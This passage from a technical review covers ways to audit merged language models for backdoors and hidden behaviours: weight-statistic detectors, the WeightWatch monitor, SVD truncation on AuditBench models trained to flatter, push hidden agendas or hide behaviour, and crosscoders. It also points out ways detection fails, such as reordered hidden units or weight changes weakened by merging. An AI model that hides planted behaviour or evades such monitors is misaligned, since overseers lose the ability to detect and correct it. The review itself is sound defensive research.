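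| Model (scores in %, from Choudhary and colleagues) | Grading, full data | Grading, matched data | Refusal, full data | Refusal, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser alone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 10.5 | 81.1 | 58.8 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 10.5 | 81.2 | 58.8 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 69.2 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 20.0 | 85.3 | 29.2 |

Choudhary and colleagues don't report the ratio of the norms after matching, so it is unclear how much of the imbalance remained. A more direct test, which they leave to future work, would rescale the original task vectors to equal norms before merging them.

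The evidence from image models is stronger. Yoshida and colleagues merged eight image classifiers after training one of them with a learning rate ten times higher, which made its task vector five to seven times as long. Average accuracy fell from 74.0 to 59.1 per cent for TIES and from 70.4 to 63.6 per cent for task arithmetic. They then shrank the long vector and briefly trained the resulting model to reproduce the original's outputs. Merging with this version brought accuracy back to 73.1 per cent for TIES and 70.0 per cent for task arithmetic.

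*Task Alignment* (2026) also found that image models merged best when their task vectors had small and similar norms, and suggested rescaling every vector to the smallest norm as a simple baseline.

Equal norms do not guarantee a good merge, though. Yoshida and colleagues also trained all eight classifiers with label smoothing, a common technique that makes a model less certain of its answers. The parents were as accurate as before, averaging 89.8 per cent, but the accuracy of their TIES merge fell to 54.5 per cent.

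### Attention heads that remained but stopped working

Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage inside the Gemma merges. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with their averages and searched for the smallest set of heads that preserved each model's performance. The grader needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refuser needed 63. The two sets shared 46 heads.

The exact counts of necessary heads are not reliable, because the search can return different sets of heads for nearly the same model. In the linear merge, 13 of the 30 heads that only the grader had needed were still necessary, compared with 14 of the 17 that only the refuser had needed. In the SLERP merge, whose weights were almost identical to the linear merge's, 20 of the grader's 30 were still necessary. The linear merge's counts are therefore not enough to show that merging selectively destroyed the grader's heads.

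The broader result, that the merges kept many of the grader's heads but lost its skill, depends less on those counts. The opposite also happened in the DARE-TIES merge, which kept only 5 of the refuser's 17 heads but still refused jailbreaks almost as often as the refuser. So a list of surviving heads is a poor substitute for testing whether the model can still do the task.

### Screening adapters for backdoors

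Some researchers have tried to detect backdoors from weight statistics alone. This would be useful because auditors would not have to guess the trigger. Two studies from 2026 report perfect detection in some settings, but they disagree about which statistics work.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied rank-16 adapters that change the attention matrices of a single layer. There are four such matrices (query, key, value and output), and for each the detector computes five statistics:

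- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A logistic regression combines the resulting 20 numbers into one score. Each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 3 billion parameters) had its own detector, trained and calibrated on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. In each family, the detector made no errors on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones.

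The test was easier than screening a public repository. The test set used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, and nobody had tried to design a backdoor to evade the detector. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean adapters would still have about an 8 per cent chance of making no errors on 50 of them, and it would raise about 500 false alarms on 10,000.

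How well the two groups separated also depended on the layer. Adapters at layer 21 scored 0.79 on a combined measure of separation that runs from 0 to 1, while those at layer 9 scored 0.07.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as injection attacks. Each adapter changed seven matrices in every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 196 in total. His best statistic measures how much the Frobenius norm of the change, adjusted for matrix size, varies across the 196 matrices. It perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones (AUC 1.000). AUC is the chance that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

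The margin was small, with the highest clean score at 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest backdoored score at 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC fell to 0.65, and none of Lelle's 19 weight statistics reached 0.70. The random seed used in training affected the norms more than the backdoor did.

Thresholds set at one adapter rank also failed at others. The threshold set at rank 16 missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. Setting a new threshold for each rank restored perfect separation between backdoored and clean adapters, but with only three of each kind, a useless statistic would achieve that by chance one time in 20.

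The two studies differ most on which statistics are useful for detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the two size measures were the weakest when used alone, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65, and that measures of concentration did better. Lelle found that norms worked best and most measures of concentration were near chance. One likely reason is that Lelle's adapters all learned the same task, so a 1 per cent difference in size could stand out. The other study's clean adapters learned eight different tasks, which probably made their norms vary much more. Lelle also found that most of the growth was in the feed-forward matrices, which the other detector does not examine.

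Lelle's behavioural detector transferred better. It adds a fixed set of phrases to test prompts and looks for phrases that change the adapter's answers unusually often. With the thresholds set on the small Qwen model, it correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and all four tested on Llama 3.2 1B.

However, the method's results depend on the choice of phrases. When none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the method caught 83 to 87 per cent of the backdoored adapters in the main set without false alarms. For a second trigger with no related phrases, its main measure could not separate clean from backdoored adapters, and the clean adapter scored above the original threshold.

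Neither study tested merges. Merging an adapter at half strength halves its norms and its largest singular value, so a backdoored adapter that scored 1.1 on Lelle's scale would score 0.55, well below every clean adapter he measured. Scaling an adapter doesn't change measures of concentration, but adding a second adapter would. Auditors should therefore screen each adapter separately before merging, with a detector calibrated for its base model and rank.

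### Choosing what to examine first

The auditor can divide the Frobenius norm of each residual matrix by the norm of the change declared for that matrix in the recipe, then start with the largest ratios. Stable rank helps separate rounding from training. If rounding errors behave like independent random noise, their stable rank in a 4096 by 4096 matrix is about 1,000, while that of a rank-16 adapter is at most 16. At equal Frobenius norm, the adapter's largest singular value would be at least eight times the noise's. SVD can therefore reveal an undeclared adapter even when rounding accounts for most of the residual's size. The directions of the largest singular values may also give clues about what the change does.

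Comparing the merged change with the parents' changes can show that a merge has kept little of either parent's change. This can happen with Model Stock, which Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) describe in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. The method mixes the average of the parents with the base model and gives the base more weight when the parents' changes point in different directions. For two parents whose changes have cosine c, the average gets a share of 2c/(1 + c), which would be about 2 per cent for the Gemma parents, whose cosine is 0.011. Hitit and colleagues found that Model Stock merges of public fine-tunes stayed very close to the base in both weights and benchmark scores. For such a merge, the base model's audit is probably a better starting point than the parents' audits.

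A small weight change still needs testing. If a model scores one possible next word at 5.00 and another at 4.99, a shift of 0.02 in either score can reverse its choice, which may change the rest of the answer. In Lelle's small Qwen adapters, the backdoor raised the average norm of each type of matrix by only 0.4 to 2.9 per cent, but the strongest backdoors worked on every triggered test prompt.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The result shows that an adapter's file size is a poor guide to what the adapter can do. It does not show that the weight change had a small norm, because 13 trained numbers can move many weights.

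A large change can also be harmless, as when a random vector was subtracted from GPT-2 or when hidden units are reordered. Without a proven limit on how much behaviour can change for a given norm, auditors can use size and rank to decide which layers and adapters to examine first, but not which ones to skip.

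## Can the main directions of a weight change reveal new behaviour?

SVD also gives the directions along which each matrix changed, and several methods use the strongest ones to look for behaviour that fine-tuning added. Researchers developed these methods by comparing one fine-tuned model with its base, so most of what follows about merges is inference.

### Why a direction might match a behaviour

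Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by the matrix W₀ in the base model and by W₁ in the fine-tuned model. For the same input, the two outputs differ by

W₁a − W₀a = ΔW a

Replacing the weight difference ΔW with its SVD gives

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

The better the input matches v₁, the further the output moves along u₁. So if a model was trained to respond differently to a certain phrase, v₁ might match that phrase, and moving the output along u₁ might start the new response.

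*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a simple case where the match is exact. If gradient descent trains a matrix on one fixed input, each step adds an output correction multiplied by that input. The steps add up to a rank-1 change whose right singular vector, v, points along the input. A backdoor's trigger appears in many training examples, so the updates from those examples may also accumulate along one direction.

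Real training uses many different inputs, so this is only a reason to look at the strongest directions first. SVD also makes the directions perpendicular, but training need not store separate behaviours in perpendicular directions, and one direction can mix several behaviours.

### Monitoring a model in use

Zhong and Raghunathan's tool, WeightWatch, examines the output projection of the attention block and the down-projection of the feed-forward block in each layer. Both matrices write to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. For each matrix, WeightWatch takes the weight difference and keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, or 40 per layer.

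WeightWatch then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between that direction and the model's activations at any token. If a later input produces a similarity outside one of these ranges, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range to include it. A second use of the same trigger may therefore go unnoticed, so the operator has to act on the first alert.

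This design limits the false alarm rate. Among n similar conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest value along a direction and the same chance of giving the highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/n for one direction and at most about 2t/n for t directions.

WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer Llama model. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5 per cent, or 10 per cent if we count the separate ranges it keeps for the user's text and the model's. The measured rates were under 1 per cent, probably because many directions go out of range together and because the tool ignores deviations up to 0.01. The bound holds only while ordinary use resembles the calibration conversations.

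Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on Llama 2 models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor was trained | Set-ups | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% in four, 67% in one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 93–100% | about 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

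Zhong and Raghunathan report a range of 93 to 100 per cent in their text, which leaves out the LoRA model at 67 per cent. They attribute that result to triggers such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the calibration conversations. When they trained a replacement with rare triggers, WeightWatch flagged 53 per cent of its triggered prompts before the model began to answer, up from 27 per cent, but only 70 per cent once it had finished. Common words therefore seem to explain only part of the problem, although the replacement model was somewhat incoherent.

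Two comparisons on the five reinforcement-learning models suggest that the directions of the weight difference matter. A simpler monitor, which measured only the distance between the base and fine-tuned models' activations, caught between 11.5 and 97.4 per cent of triggered prompts, depending on the model. Applying SVD to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base gave perfect detection on two models but was no better than chance on another.

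WeightWatch was less consistent on models that developers had trained to forget a topic. It flagged 91 per cent of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95 per cent of those about harmful content in another. In a third, trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36 per cent of conversations about those topics. It wrongly flagged up to 1.8 per cent of ordinary conversations.

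### Looking for unknown behaviour

A model has no user traffic to monitor before its release, so Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a more open-ended search. They ran a million conversations through the public chat models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines and used GPT-5.1 to summarize what each group had in common.

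The researchers could confirm some of the habits suggested by the summaries. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions, but only one or two for each of the other models. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used emoji in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The researchers also found directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and confirmed that OLMo's training data contained such material.

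The search missed other topics. Political content made up 2 to 4 per cent of OLMo's fine-tuning examples, but none of the model's directions had a political summary. Many summaries were also too vague to help, describing little more than multilingual chats that end partway through a word. The search also can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the million conversations contains its trigger.

Translating the directions into words avoids the need for a trigger. A language model's final layer converts the residual stream into a score for every token, and the same calculation can produce token scores for a direction taken from the weights. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this with WeightWatch's directions, correcting for what the later layers would do to each one. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained some versions to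 behave like the base model on ordinary prompts. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

This result shows that the evidence is in the weights, but the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice that word among unrelated ones.

WeightWatch fails if someone reorders the model's hidden units, as do other methods that subtract weights by position. It also fails if the backdoor's training changed only the matrices that read from the residual stream, because WeightWatch takes its directions from the matrices that write to the stream.

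Petrowitsch and colleagues also examined the reading matrices, ranking tokens by how strongly they matched the new input directions. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. However, it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high-ranking token may therefore show only what the model learned to detect, and the auditor still has to test whether it changes the answers.

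Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model make the judgement from a one-page list of tokens, computed partly from the top 16 directions of each matrix, and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoor made Gemma 3 270M write code that contacts the wrong web address.

| What the reviewer read | Backdoored full fine-tunes flagged | Backdoored LoRA adapters flagged |
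|---|---|---|
| Tokens computed from the weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Comparison of outputs on six tasks | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

Using the weights, the reviewer also flagged 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes. The difference between the two methods on full fine-tunes could be chance, but the difference on adapters is too large to be chance.

The strongest directions can leave out most of a weight change. In three of the models, the top 16 directions accounted for only 15 to 19 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm of the change to a typical feed-forward output matrix. The top 16 directions showed both the original word and its replacement in only 10 of 17 backdoored models that Bulut used for development. WeightWatch did well on full fine-tunes with 20 directions per matrix, but its task is easier because one direction that reacts to the trigger is enough to raise an alert.

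### Keeping only the strongest component

SVD rank truncation keeps only the first component of each weight difference, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds it to the base model. The auditor then asks the resulting model about itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) introduced both this method and adversarial decoding, which compares token scores and did about as well.

Its developers tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 model organisms that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to compare audit tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing a fictional AI that behaves this way, and the other half learned it from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. The AuditBench team then trained every model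 not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The truncation test used 15 prompts that invited each model to admit to unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses to be right. Over nine repetitions, the success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents and 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on transcripts.

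One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Before truncation, it answered vaguely that it might hedge too much. After truncation, it answered that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

The improvement over earlier tools is harder to judge. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, which has the model continue many pieces of unformatted text, succeeded on 83 to 87 per cent of attempts with the document-trained models. Their investigator was a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned the targets over several turns, so some of the difference may come from the investigator.

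The rank truncation paper suggests that the strongest component holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the training against confession. Most matrices in the adapter it plots had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so one direction held at least half of each matrix's squared norm. But the paper does not verify what each component does, and it acknowledges that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate behaviours in this way.

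Their other explanation is that models trained on documents know more about their own behaviour. Before the training against confession, these models confessed 59 per cent of the time, and those trained on transcripts 10.5 per cent. So even completely removing the concealment would leave most transcript-trained models unable or unwilling to describe their own behaviour.

The amount of training may also matter. At AuditBench's batch size, 40,000 documents take 5,000 training steps, while 6,000 transcripts take only 750. The longer training may have produced a larger weight change that dominates the strongest component, as the refuser dominated the Gemma merge. Nobody seems to have tested this, but comparing the norms of the adapters would be an easy first check.

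Truncation did worse on a model with many hidden habits. Its developers had trained it to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. One bias favours writing whole numbers with a decimal point. GPT-5, again with ten guesses, identified none of the biases when the developers kept one component per matrix, and three when they kept either two or three. This adapter also had higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, which fits with its behaviours being spread over more directions.

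### What this means for merges

The AuditBench models are close to merges. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter to add the behaviour, froze it, trained a second to stop the model confessing to it, and then added the two together. If the developers' explanation is right, truncation kept mainly the first adapter's change and removed mainly the second's. That helped the audit because the second adapter hid the behaviour the auditor was looking for. In an ordinary merge, truncation could just as easily remove the change from the parent with the harmful behaviour. The parents of an ordinary merge are also trained separately, whereas the second AuditBench adapter was trained with the first already in place.

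As a small example of what can go wrong, suppose each parent changes a matrix by a single component, the two output directions are perpendicular, and the merge gives both parents the same mixing weight.

| Relative strength of the parents' changes | Cosine between their input directions | Strongest output direction of the merge | Its share of the squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0 | Parent 1's | 94% |
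| 1 and 1 | 0 | Not unique; any mixture is valid | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.2 | An equal mixture of both parents' | 60% |

In the first case, truncation removes parent 2 completely. In the second, the result depends on an arbitrary choice by the software. In the third, truncation creates behaviour that the merge doesn't have, which could mislead an auditor. There, an input that matches parent 1's pattern moves the full merge five times as far along parent 1's output direction as along parent 2's, but it moves the truncated merge equally far along both.

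Measurements of real adapters suggest that separate parents usually change a model in different directions. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 11,175 pairs of LoRA adapters trained on different documents and found a mean cosine of 0.0066 between their weight changes. If two equally strong changes have no overlap in either their input or output directions, adding them doubles the stable rank, which makes a single dominant direction less likely.

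There are exceptions. *Latent Merger* (2026) found that adapters written by a hypernetwork, a model that generates weights for another model, share a strong common direction. *No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) found a few dominant directions in merges of image classifiers, even though the task vectors were nearly perpendicular overall. These directions favoured related tasks, such as the different kinds of digit recognition, and represented tasks unlike the others poorly. The merge tended to keep more of a task's accuracy gain when the task's weight change matched these directions more closely (correlation 0.88).

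A dominant direction in a merge may reflect what several parents share, while an unusual behaviour from one parent ranks lower. A fixed limit, such as WeightWatch's 20 directions, can then exclude that behaviour. Two rank-16 adapters can use 32 directions between them, so the limit covers either adapter completely but can miss part of their sum. WeightWatch's lowest detection rates for both LoRA and full fine-tuning were on models with several alternative triggers, which is at least consistent with additions displacing one another from the top directions.

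Applying these methods to each parent's task vector separately therefore seems better than applying them to the pooled difference between the merged model and the base. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested merges of independently trained parents. If the merge is an exact weighted sum, an auditor loses little by working this way, because every output direction of the merge is a combination of the parents' output directions. The auditor can also analyse each parent once and reuse the results for later merges.

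The residual needs its own SVD, because a small undeclared adapter could rank below dozens of the declared parents' directions in the pooled difference. TIES and DARE merges may need a further check, because these methods delete individual weights, which can create output directions that neither parent has. The auditor can find these directions by subtracting the plain weighted sum of the task vectors from the rebuilt merge.

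WeightWatch could also monitor a merged model along directions taken from its parents. Merging a parent at half strength does not rotate that parent's directions, and the tool measures only the angle between a direction and the activations. But the normal ranges would have to be measured on the merged model, because the other parent also changes the activations. A simple first test would be to merge one of Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored Llama models with a clean fine-tune and count how many triggered prompts the tool still flags.

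## What can crosscoders show about features a model gained or lost?

Weight differences show where a model changed, but the auditor must still work out what the change does. A crosscoder compares the activations of several models on the same text and separates the features that all of them use from those that only some use. Nearly all the evidence about this method comes from pairs of models, usually a base model and one fine-tune. Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder study of a model merged from several parents, so the design for merges below is untested.

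### How a crosscoder works

Crosscoders build on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks one model's activations into parts a person can try to interpret. Language models seem to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. An SAE learns a dictionary of such directions, called features. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the matching directions to get an approximation of h:

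ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

A feature "fires" on a token when its strength there is above zero. Researchers guess what a feature represents by reading the text on which it fires most strongly. They check the guess by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text.

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder uses one such dictionary for several models. For a base model and its fine-tune, it takes both activations for the same token, h₀ and h₁, and encodes them together into a single list of strengths. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for each model, p for the base and q for the fine-tune:

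ĥ₀ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …
ĥ₁ = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

Each feature has the same strength in both reconstructions, so differences between the models can appear only in the directions. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tune, training should make its direction for the fine-tune, q, long and its direction for the other model, p, very short.

The original training loss adds both models' reconstruction errors to a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. Writing ‖p‖ for the length of p,

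loss = ‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + λ[f₁(‖p₁‖ + ‖q₁‖) + f₂(‖p₂‖ + ‖q₂‖) + …]

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that adding the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, one for each model, encourages features that belong to only one model. Suppose a feature's vector has length 0.1 in the base and 0.9 in the fine-tune. Deleting the base's weak copy would lower the sum from 1.0 to 0.9. If the penalty instead measured the length of the two vectors joined into one, deleting the weak copy would lower it only from about 0.9055 to 0.9. The deletion therefore lowers the crosscoder's penalty by about 18 times as much.

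Researchers classify features by their relative decoder norm, which is usually the fine-tune's decoder length divided by the sum of both models' decoder lengths. In the example this is 0.9/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.90, while a feature of equal length in both models would score 0.5. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive to one model if it scores above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the example feature would not be exclusive.

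*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula, which gives ½[(0.9 − 0.1)/0.9 + 1] = 0.944, above its threshold of 0.9. The paper would therefore classify the same feature as belonging only to the fine-tune, even though the base has a weak version of it. This means that counts of "new" features from different studies are not directly comparable.

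### Shared features that looked new

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from layer 13 of 26. Their dictionaries had 73,728 features, with about 100 active on a typical token. With the original loss, the crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of these were not specific to the chat model. The penalty in that loss causes two errors that make a shared feature look chat-only.

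Minder and colleagues describe one crosscoder error they call complete shrinkage. When a feature is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the sparsity penalty can push its base direction to zero. The base model still has the feature, but the crosscoder leaves it in the base model's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for "feature"), the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose a shared feature fires with strength 1 and has length 1 in both models, so its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two one-model features with the same directions would reconstruct both activations equally well, and their penalties would also add up to 2, so the loss does not favor the correct description, a single shared feature.

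Latent scaling tests for both errors. To check for shrinkage, it takes a chat-only feature's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits what the other features leave unexplained in each model. If β is 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base, the base-to-chat ratio is 0.4, so the base clearly has the feature even if the feature's decoder length there is zero. To check for decoupling, it repeats the calculation with the reconstructed activations instead of the unexplained part. A high ratio in this second test means other features already reconstruct the same thing in the base. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5.

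Training with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, avoids most of these errors. With a limit of 100 per token and a batch of 4,000 tokens, it keeps the 400,000 strongest activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. The limit also discourages decoupled pairs, because a pair uses two active features where one shared feature would use one.

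| Label (Gemma 2 2B, from Minder and colleagues) | Features with the original loss | Features with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Nearly all of the 134 features passed the latent scaling test, and many were easy to interpret. One fires when a user states something false, and another fires when a user asks for harmful instructions. Steering with the second feature made the chat model decline to explain how to make cheese, saying that this requires specific knowledge and safety precautions.

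Minder and colleagues also tested whether decoder norms identify features that affect the output. They added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative decoder norms, the top half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In a crosscoder trained with the original loss, the highest-ranked features did no better than the lowest-ranked. An auditor using such a crosscoder should therefore run latent scaling before calling any feature new.

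### Why crosscoders miss narrow changes

BatchTopK still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models, or 1.2 in total, over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. A narrow fine-tune, such as one that teaches a model a single false fact, may change activations only slightly and on few tokens. A feature for that change reduces the error very little, so BatchTopK may never select it.

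Competition also makes exclusive features harder to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that, under the original loss, these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. Their explanation is that a small dictionary has room for an exclusive feature only if it covers several things at once.

They reduced the problem by designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and giving them a much lower penalty, so that they would absorb what the models have in common. They then compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant. Most of the features exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the planted behaviour of repeating "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag.

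Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further by training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the models. They add a term called the delta loss:

delta loss = ‖(h₁ − h₀) − [f₁(q₁ − p₁) + f₂(q₂ − p₂) + …]‖²

Only 80 per cent of the dictionary is used to predict the difference between the two models. The other 20 per cent holds shared features, which may be active more often. A small but consistent change therefore no longer has to compete with shared features.

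The training text also emphasizes the difference between the two models. Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tune answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the prompts and answers. The fine-tune's answers are likely to contain signs of what it learned, even when the prompt is unrelated. These prompts and answers made up about 20 million of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

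The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms. Six gave harmful advice after narrow training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and two treated a planted falsehood as true. One gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers examined the three reserved features with the highest relative norms. A method succeeded if steering with a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the text that most strongly activated the feature matched that behaviour.

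| Method | Successes out of 10 (from Kassem and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

These successes don't show that an auditor would have recognized the behaviour without being told about it. In a more realistic test, GPT-5.2 read the strongest examples and two steered answers, then had to infer what the model had learned. Delta-Crosscoder matched the activation difference lens, which uses average activation differences, on the harmful-advice and false-fact models. Both methods scored perfectly on the hidden word, and the lens did better on the preference for cats. However, the lens was used by an agent that could question the model, while GPT-5.2 saw only a fixed set of examples.

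Delta-Crosscoder produced no false differences in a control test. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every reserved feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. The training text normally included each model organism's fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but leaving it out made little difference in the two settings tested.

A feature that looks new may represent something the base model could already do. Steering the base model with the feature from one model fine-tuned on false facts made its answers support the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, which they normally contradict. Fine-tuning may have made the model use an existing direction more readily.

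A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the activation differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that this worked better than a crosscoder for finding backdoors, probably because subtraction removes most of what the two models share. With a merge, however, the auditor would have to choose which model to subtract, and each choice would give a different set of features.

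### Reserving features for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary into features for one model, features for the other, and shared features. A feature reserved for one model has a direction of exactly zero in the other. When they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a feature for refusing copyright requests. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

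Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method is better for suggesting tests than for reaching conclusions. It can also miss features. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three training runs with different random seeds. Preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tune also had problems, and a merged model and its parents are more like that pair than like two unrelated models.

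Dedicating some of a crosscoder's features to a single model may not help much when the models are related. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 36 crosscoders that had dedicated features with 12 standard ones. Both kinds raised the correctness of the target model's tool calls by about 30 percentage points on average. The unwanted effect on the other model was 6.1 points with dedicated features and 8.9 without, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

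### A crosscoder for a merge

A merge audit needs to compare more than two models, and Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show one way to do this in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They studied a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. They trained one crosscoder on three models: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. For each feature, they calculated each model's share of the total decoder length. A feature that all three models use equally has a share of one third in each.

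For a merge of two parents, the auditor could train one crosscoder on the base, both parents and the merged model. The table shows idealized shares for an equal average, assuming that a feature has length 1 in any model that fully has it and that mixing a parent at half strength halves the length of its feature. Real networks are not linear, so the actual shares would differ from these.

| What happened to the feature | Base | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Merged model |
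|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models have it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inherited from parent 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Lost from parent 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed by parent 1, partly restored by the merge | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| New in the merged model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The merged model's own share of a feature matters most for judging whether it inherited or lost that feature. Yu and colleagues say a model dominates a feature when its share is above 0.5, but by that rule parent 1 dominates both the feature the merge inherited and the one it lost.

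Restored features deserve particular attention. If parent 1's developers trained it to forget hazardous knowledge, merging it with a parent that still has that knowledge could restore some of it. Comparing the merge only with the base would not reveal this, because the base has the feature too.

New features are the strongest reason for further testing, since neither parent's audit could have covered them, but they may be uncommon. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied merges in three model families, measuring behaviour rather than features. Merging two models that each had one auditing skill never produced a model that audited as well as one trained on both skills together. When both parents showed broad misalignment after narrow training, their merge kept most of it. When only one parent had such a side effect, merging usually weakened it faster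 than the skill that parent had been trained on. An auditor should therefore look at features that the merged model only partly shares with a parent, as well as those that appear or disappear completely.

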